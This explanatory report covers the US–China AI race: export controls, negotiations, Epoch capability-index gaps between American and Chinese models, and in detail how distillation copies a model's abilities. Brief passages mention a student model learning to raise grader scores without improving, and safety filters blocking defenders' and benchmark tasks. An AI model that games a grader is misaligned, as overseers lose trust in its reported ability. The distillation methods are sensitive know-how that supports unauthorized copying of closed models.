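# Legislation or Bargaining in the US–China AI Race, and the Evidence on Distillation of Frontier Models

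## What is the AI race between the US and China, and what are legislation and bargaining?

The AI race between the United States and China is the competition between American and Chinese companies, backed by their governments, to build the most capable artificial intelligence models. People disagree about whether to manage it by legislation or by bargaining. Legislation means that a country passes laws, or issues rules under existing laws, without needing other countries' consent. Bargaining means that governments or companies agree on limits or trade concessions. How well either works depends partly on how easily one company can copy another's model. If copying is easy, a lead is hard to protect by law, and negotiators can't be sure what it is worth.

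### The models and who makes them

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. "General-purpose" means the same model can write software, translate a contract and answer a question about chemistry. A model can stop being a frontier model within months as developers release more capable ones.

The main American developers are Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, OpenAI (GPT), Google (Gemini), xAI (Grok) and Meta (Muse). The main Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot AI (Kimi), MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. In the advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused all six of copying American models. ByteDance, which launched TikTok, also builds large models. The American companies are ahead. In July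 2026 an Anthropic executive, who is an interested party, estimated their lead at six to nine months (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*).

Developers also differ in what they let other people do with their models. Outsiders can query a *closed model* but cannot download its weights, the billions of numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can download the weights of an *open-weight model*, run it on their own machines and modify it. Anthropic and OpenAI mainly sell access to closed models, while the leading Chinese developers have published the weights of many of theirs. OpenAI has also released some open-weight models.

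A developer can cut off a customer of a closed model, but it cannot recall an open model's weights once thousands of people have downloaded them. However, a closed model's safeguards can also block people who need it for defense. Clément Delangue, who runs the model-sharing site Hugging Face, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 about a hack of his company by OpenAI's models. His team tried to use closed American models in its defense, but their safeguards blocked it, so the team fought off the attack with an open Chinese model instead, according to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*.

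*Distillation* is training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, so that the student gains some of the teacher's abilities. Companies routinely distill their own models. *Unauthorized distillation*, which US officials call "malicious" or "adversarial", is distilling a closed model against its owner's terms of use.

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". The order gives the new term the same legal definition as the old one, as Stanciuc (2026) explained in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, so an "SI chip" in a government press release is an AI chip. In the industry, however, superintelligence usually means a hypothetical intellect that goes beyond human abilities. Existing rules, contracts and grants keep the old wording, and Giella (2026),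 in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found State Department and Energy Department pages that mix the two terms.

The same thing can therefore go by two names. In September 2026 the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" with China, and the Chinese State Council announced the same dialogue as the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House had said the two sides agreed to use Trump's term.

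### What makes it a race

A race is a competition in which what each side gets depends on being ahead of the other, unlike the car market, where two companies can sell to the same public for decades and both do well. The US government describes AI as a race in this sense. According to the White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* site, whoever builds the largest AI "ecosystem" gains the power to set global standards, along with economic and security benefits.

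Rewards of this kind discourage caution. Suppose each side could hold back its next model for three months of safety testing. If both did, their order would stay the same and both models would be safer, but if only one did, it would lose three months to its rival. Neither can be sure what the other will do, so each has a reason to skip the testing, and both may end up with less of it than they would have chosen together. The same reasoning applies to any other precaution a developer could skip, and to any request to slow down.

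This pressure weakens when a developer has a comfortable lead or fears an accident more than coming second. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, told the Security Council in September 2026 that his company had slowed its own development before and would do so again. Roytburg pointed out that this undercuts the industry's usual claim that it cannot leave the race.

When people call the race dangerous, they can mean two different things. One worry is that the rival, China (or, seen from Beijing, the United States), will get decisively better AI and with it a military and economic advantage. The other is that both sides will move too fast for safety and somebody will release a system that its makers cannot control, in which case it hardly matters which country built it.

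The two worries often call for different remedies. People who mainly fear a Chinese victory want American developers to speed up or Chinese ones to slow down, while those who mainly fear an accident want everyone to slow down. For the second group, an American lead helps only if the Americans use it to be careful. Many people have both worries. Anthropic has asked for tighter export controls against China, as Seth reported, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also asked the Security Council for shared international rules, starting with a ban on using AI to make biological weapons.

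### Three kinds of legislation

**Some laws deny a rival inputs.** Training a frontier model takes a lot of *compute*, or computing power, which developers measure in arithmetic operations or chips. American companies such as Nvidia design many of the best AI chips, so the US government can withhold them. *Export controls* require a government license to send listed goods or technology to certain countries or users. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers these controls.

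Chinese companies that cannot buy the chips can rent time on them over the internet from data centers in third countries. In November 2026, BIS extended its controls to cover such rentals. Its rule requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" compute to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also adds license requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS saw a risk that buyers there would pass them on.

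**Laws that protect models from copying.** A law against copying would directly target companies that ask a closed model millions of questions and train on the answers, which export controls on chips do not prevent. Congress could make unauthorized distillation an offense, let developers sue over it, or tell the government to penalize foreign companies that do it. One available penalty is placement on the *Entity List*, BIS's list of foreign organizations that US exporters may supply only with a license, which BIS usually refuses.

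Developers also defend themselves without new laws. They forbid distillation in their terms of use and close the accounts of suspected copiers. In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI urged companies to watch for suspicious patterns of use, alter the answers they give to suspected copiers, and share intelligence with one another. Companies are not legally required to follow this advice.

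**Safety laws that bind a country's own developers** can require testing before release, outside audits or reports of serious incidents, and the strictest can order a halt. California passed a law in 2025 that makes large frontier developers publish their safety plans. China has had rules for public generative AI services since 2023. Senator Bernie Sanders went much further in the week before 6 December 2026, when he called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban what the industry calls superintelligence. The standard objection to such laws is that they restrain only one country in the race. For example, an American pause would bind Anthropic and OpenAI while DeepSeek carried on.

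"Legislation" is a loose word for all this, because much of it never comes to a vote in Congress. Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act in 2018, and BIS writes the detailed rules under it. Those rules have the force of law, but BIS can issue, rewrite or withdraw them without another vote in Congress. The November rule was an "interim final rule", which an agency can bring into effect before it has dealt with public comments. Parts of it restored earlier license requirements. Executive orders are not acts of Congress either. The president uses them to instruct federal agencies, within the powers that the Constitution or existing statutes give him.

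Congress can write chip controls into law itself, and Seth described lawmakers advancing several such bills in July 2026. A statute is slower to make and much harder to undo, which can be a strength if one wants the restriction to last or a weakness if one hopes to trade it away.

### Three kinds of bargaining

**Agreements between governments** range in strength from a treaty with firm duties and *verification*, a way for the parties to check each other's compliance, to an agreement to keep talking. The September 2026 arrangement between Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, was closer to the weak end. It consisted of a dialogue and a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. Berkowitz noted that it was not clear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel.

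**Agreements between firms.** Competitors can promise one another, or a government, to take the same precautions, so that none loses ground by being careful. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of the largest American AI companies signed voluntary safety standards (CBS News, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, 2026). The companies accepted internal and external audits and scrutiny by their boards, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026). The accord may ease the race among American companies, but it places no obligations on Chinese ones.

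**Bargaining with restrictions.** A government can offer to lift a restriction in return for something it wants. Roytburg reported that looser chip controls were among Xi's top requests at the September summit. Washington could therefore trade the controls for concessions, however much they slow Chinese developers. Beijing can also threaten its own restrictions. China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures over the November chip rule, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

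If Washington lifts its chip controls in exchange for a promise, the controls no longer slow China's AI progress, so the promise needs to be worth more than that lost effect. People who think the controls work well therefore have more reason to keep them than people who think the controls are widely evaded.

Legislation and bargaining are already combined in practice. Two governments that agree on a safety standard may each need a domestic law to make their companies follow it. A voluntary accord can also become law. Open Magazine reported that the US government was considering making the September standards legally binding.

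The clearest case of mixing restriction with bargaining came in November 2026. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, had pressed for the incident channel in talks with Chinese officials. On 10 November he said that Trump and Xi would take the AI dialogue further when they met in Shenzhen the following week, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Five days later the government released the rule on remote access to chips, and BIS (2026) named the Treasury and the National Security Council as the rule's authors. Bessent's department was therefore working on a new restriction and a closer dialogue at the same time. It is hard to tell from outside whether the restriction was meant as leverage. The Shenzhen meeting went ahead anyway, and *Summarizing Shenzhen* (NCUSCR, 2026), a discussion hosted by the National Committee on US-China Relations,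 covered AI safety as well as trade.

### Timeline

- **7 October 2022:** BIS restricts exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them.
- **14 May 2024:** American and Chinese officials meet in Geneva for government talks on the risks of AI.
- **20 January 2025:** DeepSeek releases R1, an open-weight model that performs close to leading American ones.
- **September 2026:** The NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six Chinese developers of distilling American models on an industrial scale.
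- **25 September 2026:** The White House announces an AI dialogue and an incident channel with China.
- **29 September 2026:** Trump and the heads of the largest American AI companies sign voluntary safety standards.
- **19 November 2026:** The BIS rule on remote access to chips takes effect, in the week of the Shenzhen summit.
- **4 December 2026:** Trump again defends the name "super intelligence", adding that the technology might sometimes be "too super".

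## Is the frontier held by a few firms, and how far behind are Chinese developers?

Only OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have held first place on the best-known general index of AI capability since the start of 2025. Several other companies are close behind, though, and the best Chinese models trailed by about four to six months in mid-2026. Computing power and money are much more concentrated than test scores.

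### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. No single benchmark is useful for long, because models eventually score near 100% and their scores no longer show which is more capable. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, therefore combines 41 benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

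The method depends on models that took the same tests. Suppose a 2023 model took only old, easy tests and a 2026 model took only new, hard ones. Nobody can compare their scores directly, but a 2025 model that took both sets shows how much harder the new tests are. With enough overlaps like this, Epoch can estimate a capability C for each model, and a difficulty D and steepness a for each benchmark. The expected score follows an S-shaped curve:

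expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score about 50%. Steeper benchmarks separate models more sharply, but over a narrower range of capability.

The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. When Epoch launched the index, a five-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of the "time horizon" measured by METR, an evaluation group. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete about half the time. Epoch scores a model only if it has at least four benchmark results, and it refits the whole index as results come in, so an old model's score can move by a point or two.

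Epoch intends a ten-point gain to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the size of the steps depends on modelling assumptions, as it does with IQ. If that is right, a 26-point gap in 2023 is hard to compare with a 9-point gap in 2025. Measuring the gap in months avoids most of the problem, because it mainly requires knowing which model scored higher and when each came out.

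### How many companies are close to the top?

These were the best scores by company in the data that Epoch AI used on 1 September 2026:

| Company | Country | Best model | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 |
| OpenAI | US | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 |
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K3 | 157.3 |
| Google | US | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 |
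| xAI | US | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 155.2 |
| Meta | US | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 |

Two companies were clearly ahead. The other six were too close together to rank reliably, since Epoch's 90% interval for Kimi K3 alone runs from 154.7 to 159.7. The best American models have improved by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so all eight companies were within roughly half a year's progress of the top.

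The order changed within weeks. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that by 23 October Google's Gemini 4 Argon had scored 166, tying with Claude Fable 5.1 just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Claude Fable 5.2 then set a record of 174, according to *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra soon joined it at the top. Meta is further back. On a separate index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, its Muse Wonder model scored 44 in November, while Fable 5.2 scored 65. Meta also has a stronger "Full" version of Muse Wonder.

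Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three American "frontier champions" with dozens of Chinese developers that take turns in the lead. Epoch's scores show that the lead does rotate, but among four companies rather than dozens. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the company with the best Chinese model changed ten times, and it was always DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot or Z.AI. Some of the new leaders were ahead by only a fraction of a point. Still, a penalty that crippled any one of the four would probably have set China back only a few months.

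### Turning points into months

A *capability lag* is the time between one side's model reaching a given score and the other side's doing so. To calculate the lag for a particular day, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese score that day and finds the last date when the leading American model was no better. It treats models within one point of each other as equal.

Kimi K3 was about 4.4 months behind the leading American models when Moonshot released it on 16 July 2026. It scored 157.3, above the 156.2 of GPT-5.3 Codex, the leading American model in February, but below the 158.6 of GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI had released 133 days earlier, on 5 March. A quicker estimate gives a similar lag. Fable 5 led K3 by about five points, which is a little over four months of progress at 14 points a year.

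If K3's true score is at the bottom of its 90% interval, the lag is a little over five months, and if it is at the top, the lag is under three. The lag also grows by a day every day until a Chinese model beats K3. None had by 1 September, when the estimate had grown from 4.4 months to 5.9.

Averages are therefore more informative than the figure for any one release. From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14. The 14-month lag followed GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and no Chinese model surpassed until May 2024. For January to May 2026, Epoch AI measured the lag between the best open-weight models and the best closed ones, which is a fair substitute because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight. That lag was four months, or eight points. The four-month figure treats an open model as caught up unless the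 closed one is better by a statistically significant margin. If the open model has to score strictly higher, the lag is six months.

The point gap has not shrunk steadily. In *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, SCSP, a Washington think tank that studies technology competition, gives several gaps that it labels as visual estimates from one of Epoch's charts. It also compares Fable 5, at 163, with Kimi K3, at 158, but this comparison comes after the period the chart covers. The right-hand column below uses Epoch's September 2026 scores.

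| Date | Gap according to SCSP | Gap in Epoch's later scores |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | about 26 | 24 (GPT-4 over Baichuan2-13B), then 14 (GPT-4 over Qwen-14B) |
| January 2025 | about 3 | 3 (o1 over DeepSeek-R1) |
| November 2025 | about 9 | 7 (Gemini 3 Pro over Kimi K2 Thinking) |
| July 2026 | 5 | 5 (Claude Fable 5 over Kimi K3) |

The September 2023 figure is sensitive to timing, because Alibaba's Qwen-14B cut the gap by ten points within that month. The January 2025 low also partly reflects timing, since DeepSeek released R1 a month after OpenAI's o1 and three months before its successor, o3. The fall from 26 points to 3 therefore doesn't show that China was about to overtake the United States. Nor do the figures show why the gap narrowed, as SCSP acknowledges. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, argues that distillation explains less of the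 narrowing than many in Washington believe.

At the end of 2026, the gap was at most 17 points. That is the difference between Fable 5.2's score of 174 and Kimi K3's September score, and Alibaba and Moonshot both released new models in November. The lag on 11 November was at most about eight months, counting from 5 March, when an American model first passed K3's level. The Anthropic executive's July estimate of a six-to-nine-month lead was higher than Epoch's figure for that month, though he may have been thinking of his company's unreleased models.

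### Why the real gap may be larger or smaller

Unreleased models are one reason to think the American lead is larger than Epoch's scores indicate. Epoch can score only models it can test, and leading American developers sometimes hold back their most capable ones for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Chinese developers may do the same, but they have less to hold back if they are behind.

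Developers can also train their models to do well on popular tests. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't see in advance. A plausible explanation is that open-weight developers optimize harder for public benchmarks. If so, public benchmarks make open-weight models look closer to closed ones than they are.

Kimi K3 is a useful case because so many people tested it. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01 (2026), K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Axios warned on release day, in *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), that early benchmarks might overstate how reliably K3 did real work. Independent testing mostly supported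 Moonshot's results. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked K3 third overall, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and first on AutomationBench-AA, one of its tests of AI agents.

On GDPval-AA, a test of professional tasks, K3 had an Elo rating of 1668 and Fable 5 had 1760. On the usual Elo scale, a 92-point lead means winning about 63% of head-to-head comparisons. Artificial Analysis also found that K3 took 56 minutes per task on another test of office work, about two and a half times as long as Fable 5. Customers who need quick answers would therefore see a bigger gap than the ratings suggest.

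The index can also exaggerate the American lead. Several American models that set records on it are "Pro" versions, which use extra compute on each answer and cost more to run. Without them, the first American model clearly ahead of K3 is the ordinary GPT-5.5, released on 23 April, and K3's lag at release falls from 4.4 months to 2.8.

The lag differs by field too. GPT-6 Astra set a record on math benchmarks but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 on software engineering, Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. In cybersecurity, the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind in October, according to Mantell and Stewart. But a model that is behind can still be dangerous, so its capabilities matter more than its rank when assessing the risk of misuse. In a controlled test, Z.AI's open-weight GLM 5.3 wrote working attacks on six versions of Firefox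 for about $1,000 each, Bogaart and colleagues reported.

### Tests on real work

In October, Epoch also tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and judged the results by the standard it applies to people. The two top scorers, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

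*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models, and again none of the six met its employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index. On research tasks, the models recycled existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble identifying the important findings. If two models with nearly equal index scores can differ this much at work, a five-point index lead over a Chinese model is weak evidence about how those two models would compare at work.

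SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches chips and AI, built GDPx, a harder test that also covers Chinese models. It has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, finance, law and biology. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 19.3% and Fable 5.2 second with 16.4%. OpenAI and Anthropic took the first four places, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Neon were fifth and sixth, with 10.9% and 10.1%. The best Chinese model was therefore seventh at best, with no more than about half of Astra's score. The American leaders might have scored higher if their safety filters hadn't blocked some of the tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment.

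A model that scores half as high as another isn't necessarily half as capable. By the formula above, the gain in capability that raises a score from 10% to 20% on a very hard test would raise it from 50% to 69% on an equally steep test of medium difficulty. Even so, the GDPx results suggest that fewer firms are at the frontier than the index implies. Many models do well enough on everyday tasks to look alike, but on the hardest professional work two companies are clearly ahead of both Google and the Chinese developers.

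### Who has the compute and the money?

According to Bogaart and colleagues, about 72% of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The figures measure where chips are, which isn't always the same as who uses them, since Chinese companies have also rented computing time abroad. Among American developers, Google has its own data centers, while Anthropic and OpenAI rent much of their capacity from cloud companies.

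Keeping up gets more expensive every year. The amount of capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If a developer bought the same number of chips two years in a row, its share of new capacity would fall by 60%. China's supply is also more exposed to disruption than America's, according to research summarized by Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Later sections discuss how much of the imbalance is due to export controls.

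Yet a company can get close to the frontier with far less compute than the leaders use. Epoch estimates that xAI trained Grok 4, released in July 2025, with about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking, released that November, with about 4.2 × 10²⁴, less than 1% as many. K2 Thinking scored 146.1 on the index and Grok 4 scored 146.9. Epoch calls the Grok figure speculative, and neither number includes the experiments that came before the final training run. But even if the ratio is off by a factor of ten, K2 Thinking took less than a tenth as much compute as Grok 4. Later developers can use published methods, more efficient training, and whatever they learn from other companies' models.

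Few companies can raise the capital needed to lead. Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares when it went public in November 2026, according to the Associated Press. Fortune reported that Anthropic's securities filing listed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Google and Meta can draw on their advertising profits, and Alibaba on its large retail business. Smaller Chinese developers such as Moonshot have no comparable business to support them. Publishing their weights makes it harder to build up profits, because other companies can host the same models and charge less.

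Compute and the capital for the next, larger training run are strongly concentrated, although figures for Chinese companies' resources are harder to find. The capability of released models is only weakly concentrated. A well-run company with a small share of the world's chips can release a model only months behind the best one, but no Chinese company has led Epoch's index since 2023.

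## How does distillation work, and how much ability does it transfer?

Distillation can cheaply transfer almost all of a specific skill, such as solving contest math problems, if the student model is already capable. It is much worse at transferring broad knowledge. Safeguards don't transfer reliably, and distillation often weakens the ones the student already had.

### Matching the teacher's probabilities

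A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a score, called a *logit*, for every possible next token and turns the scores into probabilities. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained small models on a large model's probabilities as well as on correct answers. They worked with images and speech, but the method is the same for text. The probability of option i is

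p_i = e^(z_i / T) / Σ_j e^(z_j / T)

where z_i is the logit and T is the *temperature*, normally 1. Raising T flattens the probabilities, so that differences between unlikely options become large enough to learn from.

Training repeats these steps over many examples:

1. Run the teacher on an example and compute its probabilities, p, at a high temperature.
2. Run the student on the same example and compute its probabilities, q, at the same temperature.
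3. Adjust the student's weights slightly to reduce the divergence between the two, D(p‖q) = Σ_i p_i ln(p_i / q_i), which is zero when they match exactly.

The finished student runs at a temperature of 1.

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is" and there are only three possible next words. The numbers below are invented.

| | Canberra | Sydney | banana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's logits | 6 | 3 | 0 |
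| Teacher's probabilities, T = 1 | 95.0% | 4.7% | 0.2% |
| Teacher's probabilities, T = 3 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| Student's logits | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Student's probabilities, T = 3 | 42.2% | 42.2% | 15.5% |

The divergence at T = 3 is about 0.12. The next adjustment raises the student's score for Canberra and lowers its scores for Sydney and banana, with Sydney's falling more. A textbook would give the student only the correct answer, Canberra, while the teacher's probabilities also show that Sydney is a much more reasonable mistake than banana. Over billions of tokens, probabilities like these provide a lot of information about how the teacher generalizes.

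Hinton and colleagues tested distillation on images of handwritten digits. Their large network made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller network made 146 with ordinary training and only 74 when it also had to match the large network's probabilities. In another run, they removed every 3 from the images used for distillation. After they corrected the smaller network's tendency to guess 3 too rarely, it recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test, although it had never trained on one. It could do this because the large network's probabilities for images of other digits showed which of them looked a bit like a 3.

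Developers who own both models still use a refined version of this method. Alibaba's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes first training a small student model on a larger teacher model's outputs. The student then writes its own answers, and training moves its probabilities at each token closer to the teacher's. Researchers call this second stage *on-policy distillation*. Its advantage is that it corrects the student in the situations the student's own mistakes lead to.

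The main alternative to distillation is *reinforcement learning* (RL), in which a model tries problems and training reinforces whatever earned a good score. Alibaba compared the two on the same 8-billion-parameter model, which already scored 55.0% on AIME 2024, an American high-school math contest. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), RL raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that RL gives the student one score per attempt, while distillation gives it feedback on every token. The comparison excludes the compute used to train the teacher, which is the largest part of the total.

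### What a customer of a closed model can do instead

A customer usually can't do any of this. A closed model's interface hides its next-token probabilities along with its weights, as Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. The customer gets only text, so they send the teacher many questions, save the replies, and train the student to predict each token of each reply. This is ordinary *fine-tuning*, or further training of an existing model, and it requires no knowledge of how the teacher works.

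Text carries less information than probabilities. In the example above, the customer would see "Canberra" 95 times out of 100 and would have to ask about 420 times to see "banana" once. A long reply will almost never come back word for word, so the customer can't reconstruct the probabilities behind it by asking again.

What the student gains depends on the kind of text the customer collects. Plain answers are the cheapest kind. In March 2023, a Stanford team spent less than $600 to fine-tune Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 52,000 instructions and answers generated with an OpenAI model. The resulting model, Alpaca, behaved enough like ChatGPT that many people concluded closed models would soon have no advantage.

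Gudibande and colleagues tested that conclusion. They fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best student's answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the students got worse:

| Model | Score on Natural Questions |
|---|---|
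| LLaMA 13B before fine-tuning | 20 |
| After fine-tuning on general ChatGPT conversations | 15 |
| After fine-tuning on ChatGPT answers to similar factual questions | 27 |
| ChatGPT | 31 |

The students had mostly learned style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the student trained on the most data also used a list 81% of the time, up from 13% for the original LLaMA. The students' fluent, confident answers fooled raters who didn't check the facts.

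The third row of the table matters more for the AI race. Training on about 6,000 examples aimed at one kind of question closed 7 of the 11 points between LLaMA and ChatGPT. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that imitating a narrow skill is feasible, but that imitating everything would take an enormous, varied dataset or a better base model. Their conclusion about broad imitation has held up less well than the one about narrow skills, because their student models were weak even by 2023 standards and had no reasoning traces to learn from.

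### Learning from reasoning traces

A *reasoning trace* is the step-by-step text a model writes before its final answer. Training on traces shows the student how to get to an answer, including how to notice a mistake and back up.

DeepSeek ran the best-known comparison in its paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It started from Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and made two versions. One went through more than 10,000 steps of RL on math, coding and science problems. The other got no RL at all, only fine-tuning on 800,000 samples from DeepSeek's own much larger R1. The distilled version won on every test:

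| Benchmark | 32B model after RL | 32B model after distillation | Teacher (R1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest math) | 47.0% | 72.6% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 (math) | 91.6% | 94.3% | 97.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 55.0% | 62.1% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 40.2% | 57.2% | 65.9% |

The experiment shows distillation beating RL only for a fairly small model. DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter base model went from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME through RL alone, with no teacher, while DeepSeek's early attempts at RL on much smaller models produced no meaningful gain. The experiment therefore shows how to make a good small model once someone has a good large one. *DeepSeek-R1* says that going further may still require stronger base models and larger-scale RL.

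Distillation can work with far fewer than 800,000 examples. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking as the teacher, a closed model whose interface returned its reasoning traces at the time. They collected traces for 59,000 questions and kept 1,000 that were difficult, varied and well formatted. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on these took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips. The student solved 8 of the 30 AIME problems before fine-tuning and 15 after. When the researchers also controlled how long it reasoned, it solved 17, compared with the teacher's 18.

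Careful selection of the traces seems to explain much of the result. Students trained on 1,000 randomly chosen traces solved 11 problems, compared with 15 for the selected 1,000. Training on all 59,000 solved 16, which is statistically indistinguishable from 15. Barely half of the selected traces reached the right answer, and if wrong solutions work as training material, the student can't mainly be learning facts from them. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that the base model could already reason, having seen huge amounts of reasoning in its original training, and that the 1,000 examples only activated the ability. That is a hypothesis, but the results of Gudibande and colleagues also fit the idea that fine-tuning brings out what a model can nearly do already.

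### Agent skills, made-up tasks and grading

AI agents carry out tasks over many steps, such as finding an order on a shopping site and changing its status. A distiller can record the teacher doing this and train the student on the whole sequence of observations, reasoning and actions, called a *trajectory*.

In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, Lù and Reddy (2026) used Gemini 3 Pro to create training data for Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model. Gemini explored six websites, wrote 3,000 tasks, and attempted them. It then judged its own attempts, using hints it had written about what success should look like. The 2,322 attempts it judged successful became the training data.

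| Benchmark | Student before | Student after | Teacher | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (same websites, new tasks) | 31.0% | 41.5% | 51.2% | 52% |
| WorkArena L1 (unfamiliar business software) | 33.3% | 51.5% | 79.7% | 39% |
| WorkArena++ L2 (longer tasks, same software) | 2.2% | 9.7% | 41.6% | 19% |

The gain on unfamiliar software shows that the student learned general skills, such as filling in forms, rather than memorizing six websites. On longer tasks, however, the student closed only a fifth of the gap. Reasoning traces also mattered here. When Lù and Reddy left them out of the training data, the WebArena score was only 33.6%.

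Long tasks are hard to distill partly because small mistakes add up. One wrong click takes the student to a page that never appears in the teacher's successful runs, so the student has no example to follow. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) suggests keeping some failures in the training data together with their corrections, and describes a shift toward having the teacher give guidance on situations the student runs into.

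The teacher can also act purely as a grader. The student attempts a task several times, the teacher scores the attempts, and RL reinforces the better ones. This transfers the teacher's judgment of quality, which is most useful for tasks like writing essays or giving advice, where no program can check the answer. DeepSeek did this with its own models. It had DeepSeek-V3 compare pairs of answers and used 66,000 of those comparisons to train the scoring model for R1. But a student can learn to earn higher scores without getting better at the task. DeepSeek saw signs of this and used such scores only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's final RL stage.

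Some transfer now happens without training. *D-Skill* (2026) compares a stronger and a weaker model's attempts at the same tasks, writes down the lessons as instructions, and gives these to the weaker model before it starts. In the setting tested, with GPT-5.6 Terra as teacher and GPT-5.6 Luna as student, this worked as well as changing the student's weights.

### What limits the student?

How well a student model performs after distillation depends heavily on its own base model. DeepSeek trained Qwen models of several sizes on the same 800,000 samples. On AIME, the 1.5-billion-parameter student scored 28.9%, the 7-billion one 55.5%, the 14-billion one 69.7% and the 32-billion one 72.6%.

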